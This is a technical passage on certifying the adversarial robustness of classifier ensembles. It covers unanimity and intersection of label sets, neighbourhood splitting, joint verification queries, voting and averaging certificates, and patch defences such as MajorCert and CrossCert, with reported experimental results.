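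## Why are some cases left undecided, and how can they be settled?

In an undecided case, the members' computed sets share a rival label c as well as the label y that all members return. The sets don't show whether every member can return c for the same altered input, because each set describes one member over the whole neighbourhood.

### Why a second label survives

Let J be the set of labels on which all members agree at one and the same point of the neighbourhood:

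J = { c : for some x′ in B(x), f_i(x′) = c for every member i }.

These are exactly the labels that the unanimity rule can return in B(x), so y is safe exactly when J = {y}. The procedure doesn't compute J, but a set I that may be larger:

J ⊆ S_1 ∩ … ∩ S_n ⊆ Ŝ_1 ∩ … ∩ Ŝ_n = I.

Both inclusions come from the earlier proof that the certificate is sound. A rival label in I therefore has one of three explanations.

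| Where the rival label belongs | Explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| in J | one altered input makes every member return it | finding that input |
| in every S_i, but not in J | the members return it only for different inputs | splitting the neighbourhood, or analysing the members together |
| missing from at least one S_i | the bounds for that member are too loose | tighter bounds |

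If the rival is in J and y is the correct label, the altered input is a joint adversarial example. No method can then certify y, because the certificate would be false. In the other two cases the rival is harmless, and more work may prove it.

The analyst doesn't know which explanation applies. Running a complete verifier on each member separately would reveal any loose bounds. But even if every member can return c, the analyst still wouldn't know whether they can all do so on the same input.

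### Members that make the same mistake at different points

Suppose inputs are points on a line and the neighbourhood of 0 runs from −1 to 1. Member 1 returns b below −0.5 and a elsewhere, while member 2 returns b above 0.5 and a elsewhere. Both return a at 0, but the exact set of labels each can return in the neighbourhood is {a, b}. The intersection is also {a, b}, so the case is undecided even with perfect analysis, although no point makes both members return b.

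The analyst can prove this by splitting the neighbourhood at 0 and intersecting the sets within each half.

| Part of the neighbourhood | Member 1 | Member 2 | Shared labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | {a, b} | {a} | {a} |
| 0 to 1 | {a} | {a, b} | {a} |

The union of the shared labels is {a}, which certifies a. The intersection has to come before the union. If the analyst first took the union of each member's sets across the two halves, both members would have {a, b} again, and the case would stay undecided.

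With exact sets, splitting never enlarges the result. Suppose some pieces together cover B(x), and let S_i(P) be the set of labels that member i returns in piece P. Any label that the member returns in P it also returns in B(x), so S_i(P) is contained in S_i. The labels that all members share in P are therefore among those they share over B(x), and so is the union of these shared labels over all the pieces.

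Splitting is also safe because the result always contains J. If all the members return c at some x′, then x′ lies in some piece P, and c is in every S_i(P).

The first half of this proof can fail for computed sets, because some methods can give a larger set for a smaller region. Linear relaxation can do this because the slope of each ReLU's lower bounding line may depend on the region. The standard version of CROWN, a widely used method, sets this slope by a rule of thumb, according to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026). Interval propagation doesn't have this problem, since narrowing the input ranges never widens the ranges later in the network.

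Splitting a neighbourhood can bring back a label that the analysis of the whole neighbourhood had excluded. Let A = 2.05 + max(0, t) and B = 2 + t/2, and suppose the rule makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. For t between −1 and 1, both lines have slope 0.5 and A − B is at least 0.05, so B leaves the set. If the analyst splits at −0.25, the slope on the piece from −0.25 to 1 is 0.8. The lower bound on A − B becomes 0.05 + 0.3t, which falls to −0.025 at the left end, so B returns to the set for that piece.

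This can be fixed by keeping a label for a piece only if it is also in the same member's set for the whole neighbourhood. Both sets contain every label that the member returns in the piece, so their intersection does too. With this rule, splitting never enlarges the result for computed sets either.

### Remedies that take less computation

It is usually best to start by tightening the bounds for the labels that have not been ruled out. If ten classifiers with ten possible labels leave only "dog" as a rival to "cat", the analyst can ignore the other eight labels and needs to rule out "dog" for just one classifier. The natural choice is the classifier for which "dog" came closest to being ruled out. If the lower bounds on the lead of "cat" over "dog" are −0.1, −2.3 and −4 for three of the classifiers, a slightly better analysis of the first may be enough.

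α-CROWN, a tighter version of CROWN that searches for good slopes, does a separate search for each lower or upper bound. Removing "dog" from one member's set takes only one such search, because the analyst needs only a lower bound on the lead of one other label over "dog".

Verifiers for single networks already escalate this way. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, starts with a rough over-approximation, moves to a more precise one if the proof fails, and ends with exact analysis where possible.

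Splitting takes more work because the analyst has to repeat the computation for every piece, but it can separate mistakes that members make at different points, and it often tightens the bounds. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) recommends splitting for the related problem of finding all the inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs, where a single set of linear bounds is often too crude.

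The number of pieces can grow quickly with the size of the input. Halving the range of every number once gives 32 pieces for an input of five numbers, but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image. For images, the analyst can practically split the ranges of only a few numbers, or can split on whether individual ReLU units are active. Patch neighbourhoods are an exception because they can be divided by the position of the patch, as in MajorCert, the majority-vote method of Zhou and colleagues.

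Some cases stay undecided however often the analyst splits the input region. Suppose member 1 returns b from 0.3 up to but not including 0.6, member 2 returns b from 0.6 upwards, and both return a elsewhere. They never both return b for the same input. But if the analyst keeps halving the interval from −1 to 1, no cut falls exactly on 0.6. One piece always contains points on both sides of 0.6, so b is in both members' sets for that piece.

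### Searching for a joint adversarial example

If the rival label c remains because the members can all agree on it, tighter bounds and splitting cannot rule it out. The analyst can instead run an attack program that looks for an altered input on which every member returns c. If it finds one, the case is settled, because y is provably unsafe for this neighbourhood. The analyst may still be able to certify y for a smaller neighbourhood.

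An attack on several networks needs a different design from an attack on one. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* points out that attacking the average of the members' scores can succeed by fooling one network by a large margin while the others remain right. Its attack programs instead measure progress on each network separately and concentrate on those not yet fooled. To settle an undecided case, the analyst would give every member the same target label, c.

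As with a single network, failing to find a misclassified input doesn't prove that none exists. In 108,000 tests on pairs of small networks, the best of the three attack programs found an input that both networks misclassified in 27,703 cases. A verifier found one in 49,978, so the attack missed about 45% of the cases that the verifier found. These counts don't show how often the networks could agree on a wrong label, because the tests allowed them to give different wrong labels, and a system that requires unanimity would abstain on such inputs.

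Searching for a counterexample can take longer than computing simple bounds, but a short search may be sensible early on because finding one counterexample settles the case. NNV tries a fixed number of sampled inputs before it attempts any proof.

### Asking about all the members at once

A complete verifier can settle the case if the analyst gives it all the members in a single question. For each surviving rival c, the joint query is:

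Is there an x′ in B(x) such that, for every member i and every label j other than c,

score_{i,c}(x′) ≥ score_{i,j}(x′)?

Here score_{i,c} is the score that member i gives label c. With three members and four labels, nine inequalities must hold for the same x′. If the answer is "no" for every surviving rival, then J = {y} and the system can certify y. If the answer is "yes" for any of them, the verifier returns an x′, and the analyst runs the members on it to see which labels they give, since the inequalities also allow ties.

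When one member returns b below −0.5 and the other returns it above 0.5, the query is for a point that is both at or below −0.5 and at or above 0.5. No such point exists, so the verifier excludes b without having to choose where to split. The query also settles the case where the two regions meet at 0.6, provided a tie there doesn't count as returning b.

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* uses a similar query for pairs of networks. It joins them into one larger network with a shared input and checks whether both can mislabel that input. If the answer is no, the pair can't agree on a wrong label. A yes doesn't prove that they can, because one network might label an image of a 9 as a 2 while the other labels it as a 7. The experiments also used a shortcut that checked only whether the label with the second-highest score on the original image could overtake the right one. This saves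 time when comparing networks, but a certificate needs the full query because a different label might overtake the right one.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the language in which the verification competition states its problems, assumed a single network with one input and one output, so analysts had to merge networks by hand before they could pose a question about several of them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version that allows several networks in one query. They object to merging partly because the verifier then checks a different file from the ones people run. In the new version, the analyst declares each network separately and adds conditions that make their inputs equal.

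The analyst can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, as the members of an ensemble often do. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much faster, since a solver could reuse some of its work on one network for the other. The language doesn't allow direct comparisons between different number formats, so in a mixed ensemble the analyst can't simply set the input of a 16-bit member equal to that of a 32-bit one.

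### Why the joint query gets harder with more members

Joining n networks of equal size gives a network n times as large, and the worst-case time for exact verification grows exponentially with size. Suppose each of five members has ten ReLU units whose state is uncertain. Analyzing the members separately takes at most 5 × 2^10 = 5,120 cases. The joint query may have to consider every combination of the five members' cases, up to 2^50, or about 10^15. Good bounds rule out many combinations early, but far too many can still remain.

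*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* reports this problem with MNIST networks that had only 30 hidden units each. Queries about two networks typically took a few seconds, and only about 1% timed out. Of the queries about ensembles of five, 35% were still unsolved after 24 hours. These larger queries tested whether the average of the five networks' scores could give a wrong label. A unanimity query tests a different condition, so it might be easier or harder, but the combined network would be about the same size.

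The analyst doesn't always have to include every member of the ensemble in a query. If two members can't both return "dog" for the same image, the whole ensemble can't agree on "dog" either, so it makes sense to query pairs first and add members only when necessary. An ensemble of five has ten pairs, and a rival label is ruled out if any one pair can't agree on it.

Even if every pair of members gives a "yes", the rival label may still be impossible. Suppose only three altered images, P, Q and R, can make any member return "dog". Member 1 does so for P and Q, member 2 for Q and R, and member 3 for P and R. Each pair agrees on "dog" for one image, but no image makes all three members return it, so only a query with all three would settle the case.

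Another option is to bound the sum of the members' scores, as Jonas and Evans do when they certify an average. If y's total exceeds c's at every point, then at each point at least one member scores y higher than c. On the line, suppose the lead of a over b is t + 0.5 for member 1 and 0.5 − t for member 2. The two leads always add to 1, so this bound excludes b without splitting.

### Verifying a set of classifiers against randomized attacks

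Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, also analyse several networks together, but for a system in which only one of them answers. The attacker knows the networks but not which one will be used, so he prepares several attacks and chooses between them at random. Each attack specifies one change for every image in a data set. The value of a randomized attack is the error rate it can expect against the classifier that resists it best:

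value = min over classifiers c of [ expected share of the images that c gets wrong ].

The ensemble counts as robust at a level α if every randomized attack within the permitted size has a value below α.

The example with mistakes on opposite sides of a line resembles the one Gross and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Moving the input to the left fools member 1, and moving it to the right fools member 2. If the attacker chooses between these moves by tossing a coin, each member is wrong half the time, so the value is 0.5 and the ensemble isn't robust at level 0.5. Under the unanimity rule, the same attacks only cause abstentions, and the answer a is certified. An ensemble can therefore fail their robustness test and still be safe when all members must agree.

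The two questions come closest at α = 1. For every classifier to be wrong with certainty, each attack that the attacker might choose must fool every classifier on every image, so one attack is enough. With a single image, the question becomes whether one altered input can make all the classifiers wrong. If there are only two labels, this is the same as whether they can agree on the wrong one, except for ties, which Gross and colleagues count as errors. With more labels, the classifiers may all give different wrong labels.

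Gross and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some input in a given box makes a network's outputs fall within given limits, which was already known to be NP-hard. To express the condition that an output g(x′) lies between ℓ and u, they build two classifiers. One is wrong exactly when g(x′) is at least ℓ and the other exactly when g(x′) is at most u, so both are wrong exactly when the output lies within the limits. They express the limits on the input with more classifiers of the same kind.

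The joint query is also NP-hard, because the construction needs only one image, two labels and one altered input that fools every classifier. An efficient algorithm for all cases is therefore very unlikely, though some cases may be easy. The difficulty isn't specific to ensembles, since exact verification of one network is already NP-complete.

A randomized attack could in principle choose among infinitely many ways to change the images. Gross and colleagues show that a finite number is enough, because only the number of images each classifier gets wrong matters. If two ways of changing the images give the same count for every classifier, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other. With k classifiers and m images, the attacker needs at most (m + 1)^k ways, or 125 for three classifiers and four images.

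Their experiments were small. Most used three networks and four images, shrunk to between 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 pixels. Each network distinguished two kinds of image, such as fours and fives. They translated 29 such problems into constraints for two general-purpose solvers, with a limit of two hours per problem. The solver Z3 found an attack in four and timed out on the other 25. Gurobi, which handles mixed-integer optimisation problems, found an attack in 19, proved eight ensembles robust and timed out on two. All eight proofs took two minutes or less, but they covered only very small changes.

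The experiments also show why an attacker has to consider the members together. In all 19 problems with an attack, optimising against all the classifiers at once fooled every classifier on every image. When Gross and colleagues computed the best attack on each classifier separately and chose between these attacks at random, the value was only 0.33. An analyst who tested an undecided case with attacks on individual members could easily overestimate the ensemble's safety.

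### What to do when time runs out

If the analyst has not settled the case within the time limit, the system can abstain, return y marked as uncertified, or refer the case to a person. None of these choices weakens the certificates for other inputs.

Abstaining suits a system in which a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. The share of inputs it answers depends partly on the verifier, so a faster computer or a longer time limit can increase that share without changing the classifiers.

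A system can answer more inputs by returning labels it could not certify, but users have to know what the tag on those labels means. MajorCert tags each label to show whether certification succeeded. For an ensemble, it would be better to also distinguish undecided cases, which may be perfectly safe, from those known to be fragile because a search has found an altered input that makes every member return a rival label. A user who ignores the tag on an uncertified label gets only the result of the ordinary unanimity rule, with no guarantee for that input.

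Sometimes the system can act without settling the label. Suppose a car's classifiers agree on "stop sign", and the only other label not ruled out is "red light". If the car stops for either label and whenever its classifiers disagree, it will stop for every input in the neighbourhood.

When the system refers a case to a person, it can pass on the remaining labels and any altered input the search found. This may help the reviewer see what the classifiers confuse, but the true label may not be on the list, since all the classifiers may be wrong about the photograph. An attacker who can make many inputs undecided can also send reviewers more cases than they have time to check.

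## How does intersection compare with voting and averaging?

Most ensembles return the label with the most votes or the highest average score. They don't require their members to agree, so they answer many inputs on which the unanimity rule would abstain. An analyst can certify a vote by counting how many of the label sets used for intersection contain each label. These sets don't contain enough information to certify an average.

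### Certifying a vote by counting sets

In a plurality vote, each member casts one vote for its label and the system returns the label with the most votes. Let y be the winner at x. The analyst needs these counts:

A = the number of members whose computed set is exactly {y},

B_c = the number of members whose computed set contains c, for each rival c.

If A is greater than B_c for every rival c, the vote returns y throughout B(x).

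At any x′ in B(x), the members whose set is {y} all vote for y, so y gets at least A votes. A member can vote for a rival c only if c is in its set, so c gets at most B_c votes. Therefore y beats every rival.

No test that uses only the sets can do better, apart from ties. Suppose that B_c is at least A for some rival c. Let every member whose set contains c vote for c. Each remaining member either has the set {y} or can vote for a third label. In this worst case, y gets A votes and c gets B_c, so y loses or ties. There may be no single input on which the members all vote this way, but the sets don't contain that information.

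This test extends the voting certificate of Mangal and colleagues, though the extension is a short derivation and not a published theorem. In their version, a member whose own certificate failed counts against y for every rival, while here it counts only for the rivals in its set. Suppose five members have the sets {a}, {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Two members are certified and three are not, so the older test fails. In the new test, A is 2, and every B_c is at most 1 because no rival is in more than one set, so the vote for a is safe.

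### Neither rule certifies more in every case

The table compares the two rules for four groups of three members.

| Labels returned for x | Computed sets | Unanimity rule | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} | certifies a | not certified |
| a, a, a | {a}, {a, b}, {a, b} | certifies a | not certified |
| a, a, a | {a}, {a}, {a, b} | certifies a | certifies a |
| a, a, b | {a}, {a}, {b} | abstains | certifies a |

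In the top row, the members might vote for b, c and d on the same altered input, leaving a with no votes. The unanimity rule would only abstain in this case. In the bottom row, the third member always votes for b, so the unanimity rule can never answer, but b can never get more than one of the three votes.

Voting can certify an input x that intersection cannot only when the members disagree on x. If they all return y and the vote passes the counting test, then A is at least 1, so some member has the set {y} and the intersection is also {y}. Intersection often also certifies inputs on which the members agree but the vote fails the counting test.

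The vote's certificate is stronger, though, because it guarantees that the system returns y, while the unanimity rule guarantees only that it returns y or nothing. In the third row, an attacker who can fool one of the three members can make the unanimous system return nothing, but the voting system still returns a label.

Adding a member that returns y for x can remove an existing certificate under voting, but never under unanimity. For example, if a fourth member with the set {a, b} joins the group in the bottom row, b might get two votes and tie with a, even if the new member votes for a on the original input.

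### Votes on pieces of an image

MajorCert, the patch defence by Zhou and colleagues that combines classifiers by majority vote, uses label sets in this way. Each of its three classifiers labels one piece of the image at a time, called an ablation. The first labels vertical strips four pixels wide, the second labels horizontal strips of the same width, and the third labels blocks of 12 by 12 pixels. A vertical strip can start at any of the 32 columns in a CIFAR-10 image and wraps around at the edge, so the first classifier labels 32 strips and returns the most common label. The second does the same with 32 horizontal strips, and the third with 1,024 blocks.

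A patch of 5 by 5 pixels touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the vertical strips. The other strips are unchanged, so their labels can't change. An earlier method, derandomized smoothing, uses only this maximum. It certifies the leading label if it leads by more than 16 strips, because the patch could switch eight strips from that label to a rival. A lead of exactly 16 could become a tie, so whether it is enough depends on the tie-breaking rule.

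MajorCert instead computes a separate set of possible labels for each patch position. Suppose 18 strips get the label "cat", nine get "dog" and five get "fox". "Cat" leads by only nine, so derandomized smoothing can't certify it. Suppose that at one position the patch touches two "cat" strips and six "dog" strips. "Cat" keeps at least 16 strips whatever the attacker does, while "dog" can reach at most 11 by winning all the touched strips and "fox" at most 13, so the set is {cat}. At another position, the patch touches eight "cat" strips. "Cat" may keep only ten, while "dog" can reach 17 and "fox" 13, so the set is {cat, dog, fox}.

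Some of these sets contain more labels than necessary, because Zhou and colleagues compare each rival only with the original label. Suppose 16 strips are classified as "cat", 14 as "dog" and two as "fox", and the patch touches eight of the "cat" strips. If the patch changed all eight to "fox", "fox" would have ten strips and "cat" only eight, so "fox" joins the set. But "dog" would still have 14, so "fox" can't win. Comparing every pair of labels would remove "fox" from the set.

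Once MajorCert has three sets for a position, it checks the vote for every combination of labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example {c1, c2}, {c2} and {c2, c3}, which has four combinations:

- c1, c2, c2
- c1, c2, c3
- c2, c2, c2
- c2, c2, c3

If c2 is the original label, it wins three of these combinations outright. In the combination c1, c2, c3, each label gets one vote. MajorCert breaks ties in favour of the label with the lowest number, so c1 wins and the check fails. This result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the labels. If c1 were called c4, c2 would win the tie and the check would succeed. The intersection of the same sets is {c2}, so if the three classifiers had to agree, they could return only c2 or nothing.

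Counting gives the same verdict without forming the combinations, if the analyst applies the same tie-breaking rule. Here A is 1, and B is 1 for both c1 and c3. Three classifiers with ten labels have at most 1,000 combinations, which a computer can easily check, but ten classifiers could have ten billion.

MajorCert repeats the check for every position of the patch and certifies the image only if every check passes. Checking each position separately helps in the same way as CrossCert's pairs of positions and labels. If two of the three classifiers can return "dog", but never for the same position, and the third never returns it, "dog" never gets more than one vote.

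The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. PatchGuard is an earlier defence that also checks each position, but it does not certify the input if any rival label is possible there. The middle rows show Zhou and colleagues' best results with just one of their classifiers.

| Method | 2 × 2 patch: clean accuracy | 2 × 2 patch: certified | 5 × 5 patch: clean accuracy | 5 × 5 patch: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
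| MajorCert | 88.1% | 71.1% | 88.1% | 57.8% |
| PatchGuard, same networks | 87.3% | 69.7% | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| Derandomized smoothing, same networks | 86.6% | 69.6% | 84.2% | 57.1% |
| PatchGuard, as published earlier | 84.7% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| Interval bounds, as published earlier | 65.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 30.3% |

On average, MajorCert improved on derandomized smoothing's certified accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and PatchGuard by 0.1. Zhou and colleagues describe MajorCert's gain as 11 times PatchGuard's, which is true but sounds more impressive than it is. For the larger patch, MajorCert leads the best published PatchGuard result by 0.1 points. Its gain in clean accuracy is larger, as one would expect from combining three classifiers, but it also has to run all three.

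### Cross-checking two patch defences

A comparison of two versions of CrossCert, the two-classifier defence that intersects lists of patch positions and labels, measures more directly what intersection adds. Zhou and colleagues compared the full system with their basic version, which guarantees a warning only if one of the classifiers is robust by itself.

The full version builds its list for the voting classifier much as MajorCert does. For the masking classifier, it tries every pair of masks on the clean image. If a pair hides the whole patch region and the masked image gets the label "dog", a patch in that region might make the classifier return "dog" without a warning.

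The table gives the share of images that each version labelled correctly and certified. The patch sizes are shares of the image's area.

| Images and patch size | Transformers: basic | Transformers: full | ResNets: basic | ResNets: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 65.19% | 67.84% | 60.78% | 63.43% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 57.84% | 59.51% | 52.38% | 53.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 80.85% | 84.01% | 68.47% | 78.74% |
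| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 71.32% | 73.18% | 54.99% | 60.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 95.57% | 96.14% | 90.10% | 91.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 90.75% | 91.57% | 82.18% | 84.23% |

Most of the gains are between half a point and three points. The exception is CIFAR-100 with ResNets, an older type of network, where the full version gained over ten points for the smaller patch. The two classifiers there returned the same label and were both robust on only 14.29% of images with a correct answer, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that their training settings were poor. Intersection probably helped because the weaker classifier, though seldom robust, could still rule out the wrong labels that the other one could give.

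The intersection accounts for only part of the improvement, because the full version also warns in more cases. It raises a warning when the masking classifier finds no consistent label, even if both classifiers return the same label. These figures also include clean images that trigger warnings, so a system that abstained on every warning would give a certified answer less often. On ImageNet with the smallest patch, it would give one for between 44.68% of images, the share for which no patch can cause a warning, and 67.84%.

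CrossCert needed about 41 hours to certify the ImageNet images, but comparing the lists took only 0.2% of that time. Running the masking classifier took 83.3%, and running the voting classifier took 16.5%.

ViP uses only one network but certified more images than CrossCert. It checks whether the network's label stays the same under every mask, and it certified 73.98% of the ImageNet images for the 1% patch. PatchCensor, which uses the same test on the same type of network, certified 66.21%, slightly less than CrossCert. Zhou and colleagues suspect that better pretraining explains much of ViP's lead. If so, improving the network helped more in this comparison than adding a second one.

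The same group's later work on warnings uses only one classifier. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which masks parts of the image and also checks the network's confidence. It warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image or is labeled with low confidence. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy that gets a wrong label does so with low confidence.

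This guarantees a warning for every patch that causes a wrong label. Suppose a patched image gets the wrong label "dog". One of the masks hides the patch completely, so the masked copy is identical to the clean image with the same mask. If this copy gets a label other than "dog", the mismatch triggers a warning. If it gets "dog", then under the certificate that label must have low confidence, which also triggers a warning.

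On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 9.1 points for ViP and 0.1 for HiCert. HiCert achieves this partly by warning about more images, including clean ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a detector that warned about every image could certify all of them but would be useless. MRCert, another system from the group, also relies on masks, so the idea of intersecting the possible mistakes of two different defences appears to have had no direct successor.

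### Why label sets can't certify an average

An averaging ensemble averages its members' scores for each label and returns the label with the highest average. The members' labels don't determine the result. Suppose two members score "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, while a third scores "cat" 0 and "dog" 1. "Cat" wins the vote by two to one, but the averaging ensemble returns "dog", which averages 0.66 against 0.34 for "cat".

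An average can even return a label that no member returns.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs could answer "dog" even if "dog" is missing from every member's set of possible labels. So neither the intersection nor the union of these sets limits what an average can return.

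Label sets alone can certify the average's label only when every member's set is {y}. Each member then scores y above every rival at every point of B(x), and adding these inequalities shows that the average does too. Otherwise, the analyst needs bounds on the scores. Suppose one member's lead of "cat" over "dog" never falls below 0.3 in the neighbourhood, and another's never falls below −0.2. Their average lead is at least 0.05, so the average can't return "dog". The label sets wouldn't be enough to show this, because the second member's set might contain "dog" but wouldn't show how far ahead "dog" could get.

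Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* that averaging can be expressed as one extra layer, which turns the ensemble into a single network that existing verifiers can analyse. An exact analysis of a majority vote, however, has to consider many combinations of votes. The counting test avoids these combinations, but it ignores whether the members can cast the votes in question on the same input.

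Their experiments examine a different danger, the failure of one classifier in the ensemble. They replaced one of five digit classifiers with one trained on only seven of the ten digits, and accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points. They then used a verifier to check whether any input could make the original and damaged ensembles disagree. The verifier found such an input for most of the ensembles it could analyse, though these inputs were artificial rather than taken from the test set. It ran out of memory on every ensemble of convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The verified ensembles also added raw scores, while the ones tested for accuracy averaged probabilities, and the two methods can return different labels.

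### Can an average be less robust than its members?

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, study how the certificate of a weighted average relates to its members' certificates. They use a refined version of the Lipschitz test. A Lipschitz constant applies the same limit in every direction, so if a score can rise steeply when the input moves left but hardly at all when it moves right, the constant treats both directions as steep. Petrov and colleagues instead use S, the set of all slopes (gradients) that a score difference can have. When the input changes by δ, the difference can grow by at most

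ρ_S(δ) = the largest value of s · δ for any s in S,

where s · δ is the change that a constant slope s would cause. They call a function with this property S-Lipschitz. The resulting certificate is the set of all changes δ that can't bring any rival level with the winner.

If the members disagree at x, averaging can lose all of their robustness. Suppose one member scores "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, another does the reverse, and both are certified to keep their labels under every permitted change. With equal weights, both labels average 0.5, so the slightest change might decide the result, and the average can't be certified against any change. Petrov and colleagues prove that weights with this effect exist for any group whose members have different top labels.

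If the members agree at x, this can't happen. Take a rival c and a change δ that every member's certificate covers. Let g_i be the lead of y over c for member i at x, and let ρ_i(δ) be the most that this lead can shrink. Then ρ_i(δ) ≤ g_i for every member, so for any weights w_i

Σ w_i ρ_i(δ) ≤ Σ w_i g_i.

The right-hand side is the average's lead at x and the left-hand side is the most that lead can shrink, so the average's certificate also covers δ. The average's certificate therefore covers at least everything that all the members' certificates cover. The unanimity rule abstains in exactly the cases where averaging can lose this guarantee.

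The average can also be more robust than every member. Suppose nine members classify images into ten classes. Each gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 to a different rival, so every member's lead is 0.2. The average still gives "cat" 0.6, but each rival gets only 0.4/9, or about 0.044, so the lead grows to 0.556. Averaging helps most when each member is vulnerable to a different label, which is also when intersecting their label sets removes the most rivals.

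Petrov and colleagues show that no ensemble can do better than this. If the best member's lead is r and there are K classes, the average's lead is at most

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With ten classes, this allows a lead of 0.2 to grow by 0.356 but a lead of 0.8 by only 0.089, so members that are already robust have little to gain.

In practice the gains may be smaller still, or negative. Petrov and colleagues generated 1,000 ensembles of two to four members with random probabilities for four classes. With equal weights, about half had a smaller lead than their weakest member, always because the members disagreed. In their tests on real networks, each ensemble's certificates were smaller than its individual members' certificates for more than half of the inputs. These results concern certificates based on slopes, and another method might certify more for the same ensemble. Requiring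 agreement would prevent the worst losses, but the ensemble could then never correct a member's mistake.

### Training members to complement each other

If the gains from averaging depend on how the members differ, it makes sense to train them to differ in useful ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, work out what differences help. For a given rival, let M be the average lead of the right label at x, and let G be the length of the average gradient of that lead. They assume that the gradient of any score changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs. With weights that add up to 1, the ensemble is robust to changes of length less than r if, for every rival,

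G ≤ M/r − βr.

It can be robust only if, for every rival,

G ≤ M/r + βr.

Ensembles between the two limits may or may not be robust, and the gap between the limits widens as r grows. Both conditions are easier to meet when the leads are large and the gradients point in different directions, because such gradients partly cancel when averaged.

For example, let M be 0.5, r be 0.5 and β be 0.2. The ensemble is robust if G is at most 0.9 and not robust if G is above 1.1. Suppose two members each have a gradient of length 1.2. If the gradients point the same way, their average has length 1.2, and the ensemble isn't robust. If they are perpendicular, pushing the input in the worst direction for one member has little effect on the other. The average gradient then has length 0.85, so the ensemble is robust.

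Yang and colleagues turned these conditions into a training method that rewards large leads and penalises gradients that point the same way. To certify the result, they combine the networks and then apply randomized smoothing to the ensemble. The smoothed ensemble is a single classifier, so it needs only one error allowance, unlike an intersection of separately smoothed members.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1.5.

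| System | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 21.9% |
| Average of three networks with ordinary training | 24.2% |
| Average of three networks trained to complement each other | 30.3% |

Simply averaging three networks added 2.3 points and took about three times the computation. Training them together added another 6.1 points. These gains conflict less with the pessimistic results of Petrov and colleagues than they seem to, because a network that can be certified on only 22% of images has plenty of room to improve, and the joint training encourages the kind of diversity that the researchers' theory requires.

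A more recent system, *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), combines the probabilities from five networks trained with different amounts of random noise. Sadig and colleagues tried two methods. One is a weighted average that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. The other is the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the individual networks' probabilities, which a single outlier can't move very far. Both methods get their certificates from randomized smoothing.

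The table compares CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble. It gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three combinations of smoothing noise σ and radius.

| System | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 16% |
| CEAR, weighted average | 76% | 49% | 20% |
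| CEAR, geometric median | 72% | 45% | 18% |
| Geometric median, same noise level for all networks | 79% | 51% | 16% |

The weighted average does best at the larger radius, but a version without the varied noise that distinguishes CEAR from earlier ensembles does best at the smaller ones. On MNIST with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, the weighted average reached 87%, compared with 92% for the single network and 93% for SWEEN. Sadig and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on how confident the networks are and how large a change the system has to withstand. An operator would have to choose a method in advance, and so could not expect the best result in every setting.

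Weak baselines also make the gains look larger. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, the best version of CEAR reached 15%, compared with 6% for a single network in the same experiments. Yang and colleagues had reported 21.9% for one network at that radius and 30.3% for three. The two groups trained their networks differently, so these results don't directly compare the ways of combining them, but how the individual networks were trained seems to have mattered more here than how they were combined. CEAR also took 162 to 171 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about five times as long as the 33 seconds for a single network.

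## What have experiments with agreeing classifiers found?

The main experiments with agreeing classifiers, from 2020 to 2023, measured how many unanimous answers researchers could certify, how often networks share a mistake, and how many answers the unanimity rule discards. None measured the intersection rule itself, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what it would have gained. The closest measurement of the rule is the comparison between the two versions of CrossCert, which covers only patches and pairs of classifiers.

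### Specialists in handwritten digits

Jonas and Evans compared unanimity with two other rules. One averages the members' scores, and the other returns a label if more than half the members give it and otherwise abstains. An attacker can defeat this majority rule only by making more than half the members return the same wrong label, which is impossible if more than half are individually robust.

All the main experiments used MNIST. Each network had two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and was trained against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. To give the networks different weaknesses, Jonas and Evans used a table with a row for each true digit and a column for each wrong answer. Training made each network resist only the mistakes marked in its table. Marking the row for 3 produces the specialist in threes described earlier, and marking the column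 for 7 produces a network that resists changes that would make it misread other digits as 7.

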